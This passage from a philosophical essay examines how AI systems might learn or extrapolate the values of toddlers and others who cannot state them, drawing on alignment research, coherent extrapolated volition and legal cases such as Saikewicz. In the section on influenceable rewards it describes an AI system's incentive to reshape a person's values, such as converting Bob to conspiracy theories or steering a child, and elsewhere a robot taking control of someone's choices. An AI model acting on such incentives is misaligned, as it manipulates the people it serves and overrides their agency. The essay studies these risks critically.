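In one test, a person walks through a small town three times, eating twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. On the way to the café she takes a long detour that avoids the donut shop, as someone might if she knew she would give in to temptation. The program puts the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59, even though counting her choices would suggest that she prefers donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café, although the margin of error includes an even split.

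The same approach can describe Nell. Let *v* be the value to her of each treat she receives, and let *b* be how strongly each treat she sees pulls her to point at it. When she points at the five treats, she receives three fewer treats but points at three more, so with β = 1 the advantage of that choice is 3b − 3v. This must equal 1.1 to explain why she chose the five treats in 12 of 16 trials, which means that *b* is about 0.37 greater than *v*. Her choices fit a girl who loves treats (v = 1) and finds it very hard not to reach for them (b = 1.37), but they fit equally well a girl who dislikes treats (v = −0.37) and feels no pull at all (b = 0). Thousands more trials of the same kind would only measure the difference between *b* and *v* more precisely.

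A different kind of trial might separate them. *Less Is More* reports a second study, with 128 three-year-olds, in which the treats were hidden in boxes. Some children saw matching treats on top of the boxes, while others saw a picture of an elephant for "many" and a mouse for "few". Children made the profitable choice 49% of the time when they saw treats and 69% of the time when they saw animals. If neither animal picture attracted the children in itself, the 69% figure suggests that most of them wanted more treats all along.

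Any adult would accept this reasoning, but it assumes that the pictures let the children act on their real wishes and that the treats stopped them from doing so. The pointing alone does not rule out the opposite explanation, that the treats brought out what the children really wanted and the pictures confused them.

### Why more observation does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the problem affects all behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents her values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume the learner already knows π perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching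 her.

Even then, every reward function fits. For any *R*, there is a planner that ignores what it receives and produces π regardless.

The usual response to a surplus of explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Here are five explanations of Nell's pointing:

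| What Nell values | How she turns it into actions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Fixed habits, whatever she values |
| Doing exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Not doing exactly what she does | By always picking what she values least |
| Getting more treats | Sensibly, except that visible treats pull at her |
| Getting fewer treats | As a treat-lover like her would, because she acts on the reverse of her values |

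Most adults would say that she wants more treats but that visible treats tempt her. This explanation has to specify how strong the temptation is, when it operates and how it combines with her other biases. The three explanations above it in the table are among the simplest available, because they need almost nothing beyond a description of π, which any compatible pair must be able to generate anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but they have only informal arguments for this.

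Their argument about reversed values does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the values in the sensible explanation and have the planner reverse them back before acting, the behaviour is identical and the program is only slightly longer. A learner therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether Nell loves treats or hates them.

This argument depends on writing the programs in a reasonable language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. But it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a learner needs assumptions that do not come from observation alone. People read each other's wishes from behaviour, often in similar ways, so they must share such assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

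*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which the person is unsure of the facts and has to trade one type of mistake against another. The paper gives conditions under which a learner can recover that trade-off exactly, even if the person decides imperfectly. It avoids the impossibility result by considering a much narrower set of decisions and decision-makers.

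### Why toddlers are harder

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies equally to adults, but an adult can help by saying that an action was a mistake. If a man who smokes every day says he wishes he could stop, most people would accept this as evidence about his values. Nell cannot explain that she meant to point at the other tray.

Her mistakes are also large, and some are typical of her age. Harvard Gazette's *Which hand has the treat?* (2023) describes a study in which Brian Leahy found that three-year-olds who face several possibilities tend to settle on one and treat it as fact. If Nell opens a box that might contain a toy and ignores one that certainly does, she may have assumed that the first box has a toy, rather than preferred the risk. *Gollin's (1965) levels-by-levels approach* summarises research showing that three-year-olds generally fail to choose a larger reward later over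 a smaller one now, while four-year-olds succeed, so a model of Nell's mistakes could be out of date within a year.

A designer cannot model a toddler's errors by exaggerating an adult's, because some biases grow with age. Parrish (2023) describes experiments in which the same outcomes were worded as gains or as losses. Preschoolers responded to the amounts regardless of the wording, while older schoolchildren were swayed by it. Apparent kindness can also be hard to interpret. *Do Young Children Understand Relative Value Comparisons?* used a simpler version of a sticker-sharing choice to test the suspicion that children who gave a classmate more stickers than they kept had lost track of a complicated comparison and had not meant to be generous.

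### Children who are still finding out what they like

Sometimes a child does not yet have a settled preference to act on. A toddler who has eaten bananas but never a pear may ask for a banana every day without preferring bananas to pears.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help someone in this position. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where the player has to divide her turns between trying new machines and returning to good ones. In the paper's version, the person asks for a machine in each round, and the robot plays either that one or another. The person experiences the payout but the robot never sees it, so the robot has to work out what she likes entirely from what she asks for.

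Chan and colleagues prove that a robot which always supplies the most frequent request can get stuck for ever. If a toddler enjoyed her first banana, she may keep asking for bananas, the robot will keep serving them, and neither will learn whether she prefers pears. A robot that allows for her inexperience occasionally serves something else and watches whether her requests change. They also prove that a robot can find the best option in the long run, provided that the person most often asks for whatever has worked best for her so far.

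They then trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four machines, each paying 1 or 0. Some of these people usually asked for the machine that had paid best so far, but occasionally made a random request. A robot trained to help that type of learner raised their total payout by 2.13, while one that assumed they already knew what they liked lowered it by 3.95. Other simulated people repeated a request after a success and switched after a failure. A robot trained to help this second type raised their total payout by 3.75, while the one that assumed they already knew what they liked lowered it by 1.97.

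People who switch after every failure do badly on their own, but they are easy to help because each request reveals how the last round went. This is encouraging for learning what toddlers value, since they usually make it obvious when they dislike a food. However, the evidence comes only from simulations in which each slot machine's odds stay fixed, whereas a child's tastes change, partly because of what adults give her.

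### Values that change, and systems that change them

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having a different reward function for each state of mind she could be in. A state of mind, θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. The same event can therefore get different scores under different θ, so a designer has to choose which θ's reward function to use.

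In the main example given by Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores that at −100, but once he believes them he will score it at +100. Suppose the designer has the system score each step by Bob's values at that step. The system then loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change a person if the changed person could be better satisfied on average. A system that helped to bring up a child might plan decades ahead, so it could have this incentive.

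They compare eight ways of choosing who does the scoring. Applied to a child, these are:

| Name | Who scores the child's life | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The child as she is at each moment | Rewards the system for making her easier to please |
| Final | The person she is at the end | Gives the system an even freer hand, because her earlier objections do not count |
| Initial | The child as she is at the start | Can hold her to early tastes and leave her later self miserable |
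| Natural shifts | The people she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to develop better values than those, and may still steer her |
| Constrained real-time | The child at each moment, but the system may not alter how her values would have developed | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The child now, with no planning ahead | Can still change her, and misses long-term harm |
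| Privileged | One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each with a veto over anything worse for her than inaction | Often rules out everything except inaction |

All eight either risk influencing the person in ways they would not want or make the system too cautious to be useful. The examples are tiny and assume that the system already knows every reward function, but knowing these functions better would not remove the conflict between them.

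Hibbard's present-day judges resemble the "initial" option, except that a parent scores in the child's place. If a two-year-old scores for herself, the system might serve her wishes at that age for the rest of her life. Under ParetoUD, a two-year-old who notices only the needle might veto every vaccination, even though the rule looks safe for someone who cannot consent.

Natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD all compare the system's plan with what would happen if it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline can be hard to define. For a child, it depends heavily on the system's job. If the system is a homework tutor and does nothing, the child's parents and teachers still bring her up. If it is her main carer and does nothing, she is neglected, and almost any upbringing looks good by comparison.

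Later papers have mostly made the question more precise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes people who are still forming a moral view, whose later answers deserve more weight, from people whose answers merely fluctuate. A system learning values has to know why answers changed before it can choose how to respond, and a small child's answers change for both reasons at once. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system's success at satisfying expressed preferences does not show whether it respects people or gets their agreement by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to redefine alignment as regulating how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. Applying that proposal to children would require a theory of how to bring them up.

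### Asking the guardian about mistakes

A system could ask the guardian what mistakes the child makes, then use the answers to help infer the child's values from her behaviour. Nell's father might say that she grabs at any food she can see, that she refuses her coat because she forgets how cold it was yesterday, and that her refusals after six in the evening don't mean much.

This makes good use of what parents know. Nell's father has watched thousands of her choices and seen which ones ended in tears. His claims can also be tested. If he puts the pull of visible treats at b = 1, then *v* is about 0.63, and Nell should make the profitable choice about 87% of the time once pictures replace the treats. If he puts it at 0.5, she should make that choice only about 60% of the time. A few dozen trials would show which estimate is closer, as long as everyone accepts that the pictures exert no pull.

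But a guardian who describes the child's mistakes can still control the answer. Any reward function can explain the child's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so he can obtain almost any values he likes by choosing which of her actions to call mistakes. A father who wants to move abroad could put his daughter's refusal down to confusion and treat her excitement about the aeroplane as sincere. A designer could limit this by asking about mistakes in general terms, before anyone knows which decision is at stake, and by applying the answers equally to all the child's choices, whether or not the guardian likes them. Grandparents, nursery staff and developmental research could provide independent estimates of the mistakes she is likely to make.

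Even if the guardian is honest, the system could also make too many of the child's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot which best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. Taking control is right when a toddler runs towards a road. But a system with a long and accurate list of Nell's mistakes would have a reason to make nearly all her choices for her, even though she needs practice at choosing.

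With these limits, watching a child and asking her questions seems to work better than doing either alone for everyday matters such as food, sleep and company. It helps much less in deciding whether to move abroad. A seven-year-old's daily choices show that she loves her grandmother, but not how she would weigh that against growing up in another country.

### Whether there is a preference to find

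The discussion so far has assumed that the child has preferences and that the difficulty lies in finding them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption for adults too. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which makes preferences a poor substitute for values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on AI alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current training methods treat collected preferences as uniform and unchanging.

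The criticism is stronger for children. A woman who has never thought about whether a quarry should become a lake can work out a preference from other things she cares about, such as jobs, noise and swimming. A two-year-old also cares about things, but she cannot combine them into a view about the quarry, so there is no hidden preference for a better learner to discover. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes a similar point about adults who face options with no common measure. They may have no preference either way but still have to pick something, and a learner that sees only the pick cannot tell whether it reflects a preference.

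Sotala suggests looking at feelings instead. Wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and he thinks liking is the better guide to what matters to people. On his preliminary definition, values are concepts that carry good or bad feelings because of past rewards. Nell's face when the monkey gets the five treats may then be better evidence of her values than her pointing. This could work for many things she already knows, but it gives little evidence about how she would value futures she has never experienced.

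Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow the norms of a social role instead of anyone's preferences. A good tutor should be patient, honest and able to tell when a child is tired, but does not need to know how much utility she gets from fractions. This is close to a best-interests standard that uses the norms of the job as a guide to what is good for the child. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that such norms, like preferences, can conflict with no common measure for weighing them. For example, a nanny should both comfort a frightened child and encourage her to be brave.

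Someone also has to decide what the norms are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. A two-year-old has a large stake in how her nanny behaves, but she cannot negotiate, so an adult would have to do it for her.

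## Coherent extrapolated volition: working out what the child would come to want

A system could try to predict what a child would want if she were older and understood more, instead of asking a parent or watching the child. In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a superintelligent AI system would work out what people would want under better conditions and act on those wishes wherever they agreed.

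Coherent extrapolated volition also doesn't have a parent answer for the child. But a baby has to grow up before she has views on most things, and those views would depend on the childhood she had.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

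He describes what is wrong with giving Fred box A in four ways. Fred would be happier with box B. He would later regret choosing A, but not B. He wanted the diamond, and asked for A only because he thought it was there. And he would have chosen B if he had known the facts. All four favour box B in Fred's case, but they can conflict for a child whose parents are choosing her way of life, because what she later regrets depends partly on who she has become.

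Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how he would want someone to program a safe AI system. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer would probably depend on how those years went. Today's Fred might not recognise the man who gave it. But Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

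In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the system models every person's mind and estimates what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, had more of the character they wish to have, and had grown up further in the company of others. Yudkowsky wants this estimate to approximate what would happen if someone gave you new knowledge, had you think for a year, or looked at your opinions after fifty years of growing up. An adult would begin those fifty years with opinions already formed, while a baby would form nearly all of its opinions during them.

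### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far such a prediction can be trusted.

| Measure | What it captures | Example | In a young child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | How unpredictable the person's eventual wishes are | A 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow | A baby could become a nun, a soldier or a physicist |
| Muddle | How far the wishes contradict each other | Refusing a banana if offered one, and complaining if not | Slight at six months, severe at two years |
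| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person now, and how firm the steps towards it are | Fred's wishes about computer code | A baby cannot follow any explanation |

A wish is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. The girl in the earlier example might agree to move abroad as soon as she heard that her grandmother was coming too. A wish is at medium distance if it would seem obvious to the person only after long education and argument. It is at long distance if the person could not yet understand it, as a six-month-old could not understand any view she might one day hold about schools.

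In a baby, the two parts of distance can differ, because a conclusion that is impossible to explain to her may still be reached by firm steps. She cannot understand why she needs medicine for an ear infection, but the step from her crying to the conclusion that she wants the pain to stop is very firm. The steps from her present mind to an opinion about boarding school are not firm at all. A system that went only by what it could explain to her would treat the medicine and the boarding school alike, since she can understand neither.

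Much of a baby's spread comes from decisions that other people have yet to make, such as which language to speak to her and which religion, if any, to bring her up in, rather than from the random, unknown or hard-to-compute events Yudkowsky has in mind. A system that influences those decisions can make her future wishes more predictable simply by steering her towards one of the adults she might become.

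When spread is great, Yudkowsky would leave options open and wait for people to decide. He is writing about the future of humankind, but the approach also suits a single child. He also wants stronger agreement before the system makes something happen than before it prevents something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, if most of the adults a baby might become would love music, a system should protect her hearing, but it need not make her practise the violin.

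He partly withdrew these weightings in the same essay because he came to think that they belonged to a world people might choose through CEV, and not necessarily to the system's initial design. He kept the rule that when the predictions are too chaotic, the system should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. This rule is sensible for an AI system, but it doesn't work for raising a baby, which can't be postponed.

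Yudkowsky is much stricter about what people may do to each other. He says a helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree with, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". He describes parents and children as a dangerous exception that society recognises. Both reasons for the rule also apply to parents. They know their children well, but they have to extrapolate much further and have more power to interfere.

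### Whether infants count

Yudkowsky uses infants as one example of why the system should not simply carry out each individual's own extrapolated wishes. If infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease were each extrapolated alone, they might lack the moral and social complexity to want what most people would call rescue. A baby's genes and parents direct her towards adulthood, but he thinks nothing in her mind at six months does. Adding knowledge and speed to that mind might produce only a "super-infant".

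Yudkowsky would let everyone's combined volition decide how freely children may choose what they become. People might decide, for example, that a six-year-old must grow into an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to become next. He does not claim to know that this rule is right, and says that a later civilisation might prefer to let infants go their own way.

This brings back a guardian, with humanity's extrapolated volition replacing the parent. Even within the calculation, the system has to add a human upbringing that the baby's own mind does not call for. Humanity as a whole is probably a safer guardian than an abusive father, but it is still choosing the upbringing for the child.

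Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, is clearer about who is included. The system extrapolates all living humans, and very young children are on the list along with uncontacted tribes and any frozen people whom someone could revive. It gives four reasons for including people who have no power over the project:

- Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems worse than ignoring those of the dead.
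- They will be present in the future that the system shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence if the system left them out.
- "All living humans" is a simple boundary that people can agree on.

Of the four reasons, the one about the future is the strongest for children, because they will live in it longest. None of the four explains how to work out what a child would come to want.

Including children in the extrapolation may not give them much influence. On Yudkowsky's original account, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A baby's eventual wishes about schools or governments vary so much across the adults she might become that they would add almost nothing to either side. Her wishes would count most on matters where nearly all those possible adults agree, such as not wanting brain damage.

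Adults with dementia raise a different problem. Yudkowsky insists that extrapolation must start from the current self, so for the woman who once prized her intellect, it would start from the person who now enjoys her garden. But giving her more knowledge and faster thought might bring back much of her earlier self, including the wish not to live with dementia. The system would have to decide whether the result was still an extrapolation of her current self or a return to the earlier one.

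### Whether simple minds have wishes to extrapolate

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret defends extrapolating much simpler minds than Fred's. He argues that CEV should include every sentient being, meaning any being that can have good or bad experiences. If CEV extrapolated only men, it would protect women only as far as men turned out to care about them, and he thinks animals are in the same position when CEV extrapolates only humans.

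In reply to the objection that a squirrel has no considered wishes, Moret argues that any sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. A squirrel cannot reflect on its goals, but no human can work out his own extrapolated volition unaided either. In both cases, the system supplies the missing abilities. If it can work out how a human's wishes would change with greater abilities, Moret sees no reason in principle why it could not do the same for a squirrel.

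Moret writes about animals, but his argument applies at least as well to babies. He makes a good case for including them but is less convincing about what their extrapolated wishes would be, and he says we have no idea what a squirrel's would look like. The more ability the system adds, the less clear it is whether the resulting wishes belong to the original being or come from the process that changed it.

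Moret considers a related worry, raised by Roman Yampolskiy, that CEV would replace people with enhanced versions of themselves. He answers that the system would enhance only models of people's minds, leaving the people themselves unchanged. He adds that people who later chose to be enhanced themselves could survive it under certain conditions, which he takes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, the change should be gradual and preserve the person's memories and many of her basic desires, and she should choose each step freely and competently.

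An ordinary childhood does not meet all these conditions, since nobody remembers being six months old and no baby chooses her upbringing. The grown woman is still the same human being as the baby, so the conditions may be stricter than survival requires. But survival does not settle whose wishes the adult has, because the clown's son and the banker's son both survive childhood and each may want what his father wanted.

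A more useful test is to model the same baby growing up through different childhoods. If she would want to be free of pain after all of them, the wish does not depend on any particular childhood, and the system can fairly call it hers. But the childhoods explain the difference if she would want to live by the sea after one and in the mountains after another. The court in the Saikewicz case faced a similar difficulty when it asked what a man who had never been able to decide would have decided.

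To run this test, the system would have to model many childhoods, including some bad ones. Yudkowsky worries that a model of a person might become so detailed that it is itself a person. A ban on such models might limit how accurately the system can predict individuals. He hopes that predictions about humanity as a whole would still be good enough, but that would not help a system deciding about one child.

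### Glad either way

The adult whose wishes the system consults will have grown up under the decisions the system is trying to judge. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) examines the everyday version of this reasoning, in which a parent tells a child "you'll be glad I did it".

Howard begins with the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see its wisdom. This description fits piano lessons well, but it also fits a supposedly true story about an old clown of the Fratellini family. He said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted that his son would be grateful, but Howard thinks he was obviously wrong to do it.

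John Rawls had a stricter view. He imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up one philosophical belief for another, and held that the patient's later approval does nothing to justify the treatment. Howard thinks this goes too far, because every value has causes. A woman whose parents made her learn the piano may be glad of it for good reasons, even though she has those reasons only because of the lessons.

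Her own proposal is to predict the person's attitude under each option and ask whether that attitude would be reasonable. A decision has good support if the person would be glad of it and would regret the alternative. Choosing box B for Fred easily meets this standard, since he would be satisfied with B and regret A. The table applies the method to three of Howard's cases and an invented one about an ear infection.

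| Decision | Attitude afterwards if it happens | Attitude afterwards if it does not | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treating a baby's ear infection | Glad | Regrets the damage to her hearing | Treat it |
| Breaking the future clown's legs | Glad, but perhaps only because he has had to make the best of it | Glad, and reasonably so | Do not break them |
| Giving a deaf baby cochlear implants | Glad, and reasonably so | Glad, and reasonably so | No answer |
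| Going to school, for a boy who is never content | Wishes he had stayed at home | Wishes he had gone | No answer |

Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, are the hardest case for CEV. Doctors generally expect the best results for spoken language when a child receives them before the age of three, although advocates for deaf people dispute that measure of success. A deaf man may value sign language and the Deaf community as central to his life, while the same man with implants might value the life they gave him. Howard stresses that this means the parents have to decide on other grounds, not that the two choices are equally good.

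The same thing can happen to the girl whose parents might move abroad. Suppose a system predicts these ratings from the two women she could become:

| | Her rating for having moved | Her rating for having stayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman who grew up abroad | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The woman who grew up at home | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each woman prefers her own childhood. If the system weights their ratings by how likely each woman is to exist, the result depends on what it expects the family to do. With a 90% chance of moving, moving scores 0.85 and staying scores 0.53. With a 10% chance of moving, moving scores 0.45 and staying scores 0.77. In both cases, the system recommends the choice it already expected the family to make.

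Giving the two women equal weight produces a tie at 0.65, but equal weighting is not neutral either. If the family could move to either of two countries, and the system counted a separate woman for each, growing up abroad would get two votes and staying would get one. Yudkowsky noticed the general problem, writing that CEV's output would be a major influence on the future it drew on, and that he was still working out how to avoid an infinite recursion.

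He might reply that CEV consults idealised adults, who know more than the real ones and have thought for longer. This should help when an adult is glad only because she is mistaken. A clown who believed that no other life could have made him happy might change his mind if he learned about some others. But Howard discusses an argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman that people can reasonably prefer the life that made them who they are, even if another would have been better. The woman who grew up abroad may know everything about the childhood she missed and still prefer the life that includes her husband and friends, because her attachment to them need not be a mistake that more knowledge would correct.

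Howard's method rejects the clown's gladness because his father took away so many of his options. People in that position often come to prefer what they can still have, so the father could not tell whether his son really approved or was making the best of things. Howard thinks the mother of a deaf baby can reasonably deny that leaving him without implants reduces his options in the same way. Her method therefore relies on a judgement about which upbringings leave a child enough choice.

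### Feinberg's open future

Parents have to shape their children's values, but liberals usually think it is wrong to impose values on other people. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls this the liberal dilemma of childrearing. The most popular answer comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an open future.

Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, sets out and criticises Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. Adults have rights to make certain choices, such as which religion to follow. Children cannot exercise these rights yet, so Feinberg says that others must hold them in trust. Such a right can be violated before the child is able to exercise it. For example, someone who cut off a two-month-old's legs would violate her right to walk down the pavement when she is older. *Child's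 Right to an Open Future* (2001), a discussion of Feinberg's essay, says the trustee protects the child's rights partly against the child herself, and presumably against her parents too.

Feinberg saw a circularity in the idea that parents should promote the self-determination of the adult their child will become. Parents help to determine who that adult is through their choices, so they seem to be consulting someone they are creating. Millum reports that Feinberg found this almost paradoxical. Feinberg replied that heredity and early environment have already given the child certain leanings before any question of education comes up. He thought parents should respect those leanings from then on, so that she contributes as much as possible to the adult she becomes.

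For a system, this would mean extrapolating in small steps. It would notice that a baby is drawn to music or to other children, give her more of that, and look again at what she wants, rather than pick one of her possible adult selves and work backwards. Yudkowsky similarly writes that extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self".

This reply reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Parents largely determine a child's early environment, so by the time she has leanings to respect, some of them come from her parents. Millum adds that respecting a child's leanings is good for her in some cases but not in others. A lazy child still benefits from exercise, and a shy one from practice at talking to people. Most of us would also criticise parents who left their daughter to work out for herself whether cruelty was wrong.

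### Critics of the right

Millum mainly objects that the right does not specify which options to protect. Feinberg sometimes writes as if children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible, and at other times mentions only "key" options. Millum thinks deriving children's rights from adult ones supports the first, more demanding version, because it gives no reason to protect some adult choices and not others.

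The demanding version implausibly requires parents to give every eighteen-year-old the means to publish a newspaper, because adults have a right to publish one. Requiring parents only to avoid closing options does not help much. In one of Millum's examples, a sect admits only people baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter at home, free of charge. By refusing, Graeme ensures that she can never join. In another, Shamina takes a better job in a different city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one language fewer. It is hard to believe that either parent has violated a child's rights.

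Millum also finds no valid argument for the right to an open future in Feinberg's essay. Cutting off a baby's legs is already wrong because of what it does to the baby now. It also destroys an ability, which is worse than removing some of the occasions for using it. A future right to choose doesn't create a present one either. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow.

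The example of the pen shows that a future decision is not a present refusal, but the future decision may still matter. Unlike Amitabh, a baby cannot speak for herself today, and an irreversible act may leave her nothing to decide later. Millum can accept this, because he argues in *No right to an open future* that any justified demands made in the name of that right can rest on the child's interests or on other, less disputed rights. If so, keeping options open is one part of what is good for a child, and a system would have to weigh it against the rest.

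The right also gives little guidance about shaping values. Millum argues that a right derived from adult rights cannot forbid parents from influencing their children's preferences, because other people may change an adult's preferences by honest means, such as telling him that heavy drinking increases the risk of cancer. But he thinks some ways of influencing children are wrong. Brainwashing a child damages her ability to think for herself, and teaching her racial prejudice may affect her long after she has rejected the beliefs behind it. An older child who can already make some decisions deserves at least some of the protection from manipulation that an adult deserves.

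These limits would be useful to a system that helped bring up a child. It could explain why the family goes to church and answer her questions, but it could not hide other views from her or exploit her fear of being left out. The limits would not settle whether the system should encourage her to believe.

### What keeping options open would tell a system to do

Even without a precise right, a system could follow some reasonable rules. It could postpone irreversible decisions when waiting does the child little harm, as with cosmetic surgery. It could give priority to abilities that almost any adult would use, such as reading, reasoning and getting on with people. It could also refuse to do anything that nearly all the child's possible adult selves would condemn, even if one of them would be pleased. The last rule would forbid breaking the clown's legs. It would also count against trapping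 Cleo in her home town before the handover, because many of the women she could become would want to leave.

The rules work less well when the system has to compare options. It can't just count them, because being able to read matters more than having a hundred more breakfast cereals to choose from. It could weight each option by how likely the child is to want it later. But a girl who never hears a violin will probably not miss the chance to play one, so the weights would depend on her upbringing and the method would be circular again.

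Waiting can also close options. Parents who postpone the decision about cochlear implants until their son can make it himself have mostly ruled out the best results for spoken language. A violinist who starts at eighteen will probably never catch up with one who started at five. If two churches each accepted only people they baptised as infants, and rejected anyone the other had baptised, no upbringing could keep both open to a child.

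An upbringing designed for openness isn't neutral either. Parents who introduce their daughter to six religions and commit her to none deprive her of the experience of growing up inside one. As an adult, she may value choice above belonging and be glad that they kept her options open. Her approval would be no better evidence than that of a woman who is glad she had a devout childhood.

Extrapolation is therefore better at ruling out upbringings than at choosing among those that remain. For the girl who might move abroad, it would rule out keeping her out of school in either country, then leave the decision about the move to her parents. Millum thinks that Shamina may weigh her own interests against her son's once he is doing well enough, and it seems right to give the girl's parents the same freedom. A system that had to find the one future the girl would have wanted would need to choose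 between the wishes of the woman she would become if she moved and those of the woman she would become if she stayed.

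## The Saikewicz case: deciding for a man who had never been able to decide

Most children grow up, so someone extrapolating a child's wishes can try to predict what the adult will want. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had never been able to make a decision about medical treatment, and never would be. In 1976, after doctors found that he had leukaemia, the Massachusetts courts had to decide whether he should have chemotherapy. They did so by asking what he would have chosen himself.

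*Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (Liacos, 1977), the opinion of the state's highest court, describes a man with a profound intellectual disability and a mental age of about two years and eight months. Saikewicz was physically strong, but he could not speak and made his wishes known with gestures and grunts. When staff asked whether he was in pain, he could not give an answer they understood. He had lived in state institutions since 1923. The only relatives officials could find were his two sisters, and neither wanted to be involved.

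Doctors diagnosed the leukaemia on 19 April, and a week later the head of the institution asked a judge to appoint someone to decide for Saikewicz. On 5 May the judge appointed a guardian ad litem, who represents a person in a single court case. The guardian filed his report the next day and advised against treatment.

Chemotherapy could not cure Saikewicz, but it offered a 30–40% chance of remission, a temporary return to normal that would probably last two to thirteen months. The drugs would make him much sicker at first, with nausea, anaemia and a risk of fatal infection. He might need a drip for 12 or 24 hours a day for up to five days. The doctors expected to have to restrain him, because he would not understand the drip and was strong enough to pull it out. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, in little discomfort. The judge ordered that he should not have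 chemotherapy. Saikewicz died that September, without pain.

### What he would have chosen

Most people who can choose for themselves in this situation accept chemotherapy. The judge counted that in favour of treating Saikewicz, along with the chance of a longer life. The factors he counted against treatment were Saikewicz's age, his inability to cooperate, the side effects, the low chance of remission, the certainty of immediate suffering, and the quality of life Saikewicz could expect even in remission.

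The higher court agreed with the result and used the case to set a test. Liacos began from equality. A competent adult may refuse painful treatment that can only postpone death, and he thought that people should not lose this right just because they cannot exercise it themselves. A court therefore had to use substituted judgement, deciding as the patient would, rather than order treatment every time.

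So he had to explain why Saikewicz would have disagreed with most people. He compared Saikewicz with Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a permanent vegetative state, whose father had won a New Jersey case that allowed him to have her respirator turned off. Her father could draw on years of knowing her. It was also reasonable to consider what most people would want in her condition, because anyone with the same brain damage would be in the same position.

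Unlike Saikewicz, most people offered chemotherapy know why they are in pain, and their hope makes it bearable. Liacos thought the fair question was whether most people would accept the treatment if they knew only that something unfamiliar would happen to them, that it would hurt, that they would be taken to a strange place and perhaps tied down, and that the benefit was beyond their understanding.

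He concluded that the decision should be the one the patient would make if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". By this test, the court found that Saikewicz would have refused. Anybody would consider the side effects and the poor odds, but Saikewicz would also have been frightened and in pain without ever knowing why.

Liacos firmly rejected any suggestion that a disabled man's life was worth less than other people's. He took the judge's phrase "quality of life" to mean the pain and disorientation the treatment would cause. This reading is generous, because the judge was describing Saikewicz's life in remission, when the worst of the treatment should have been over.

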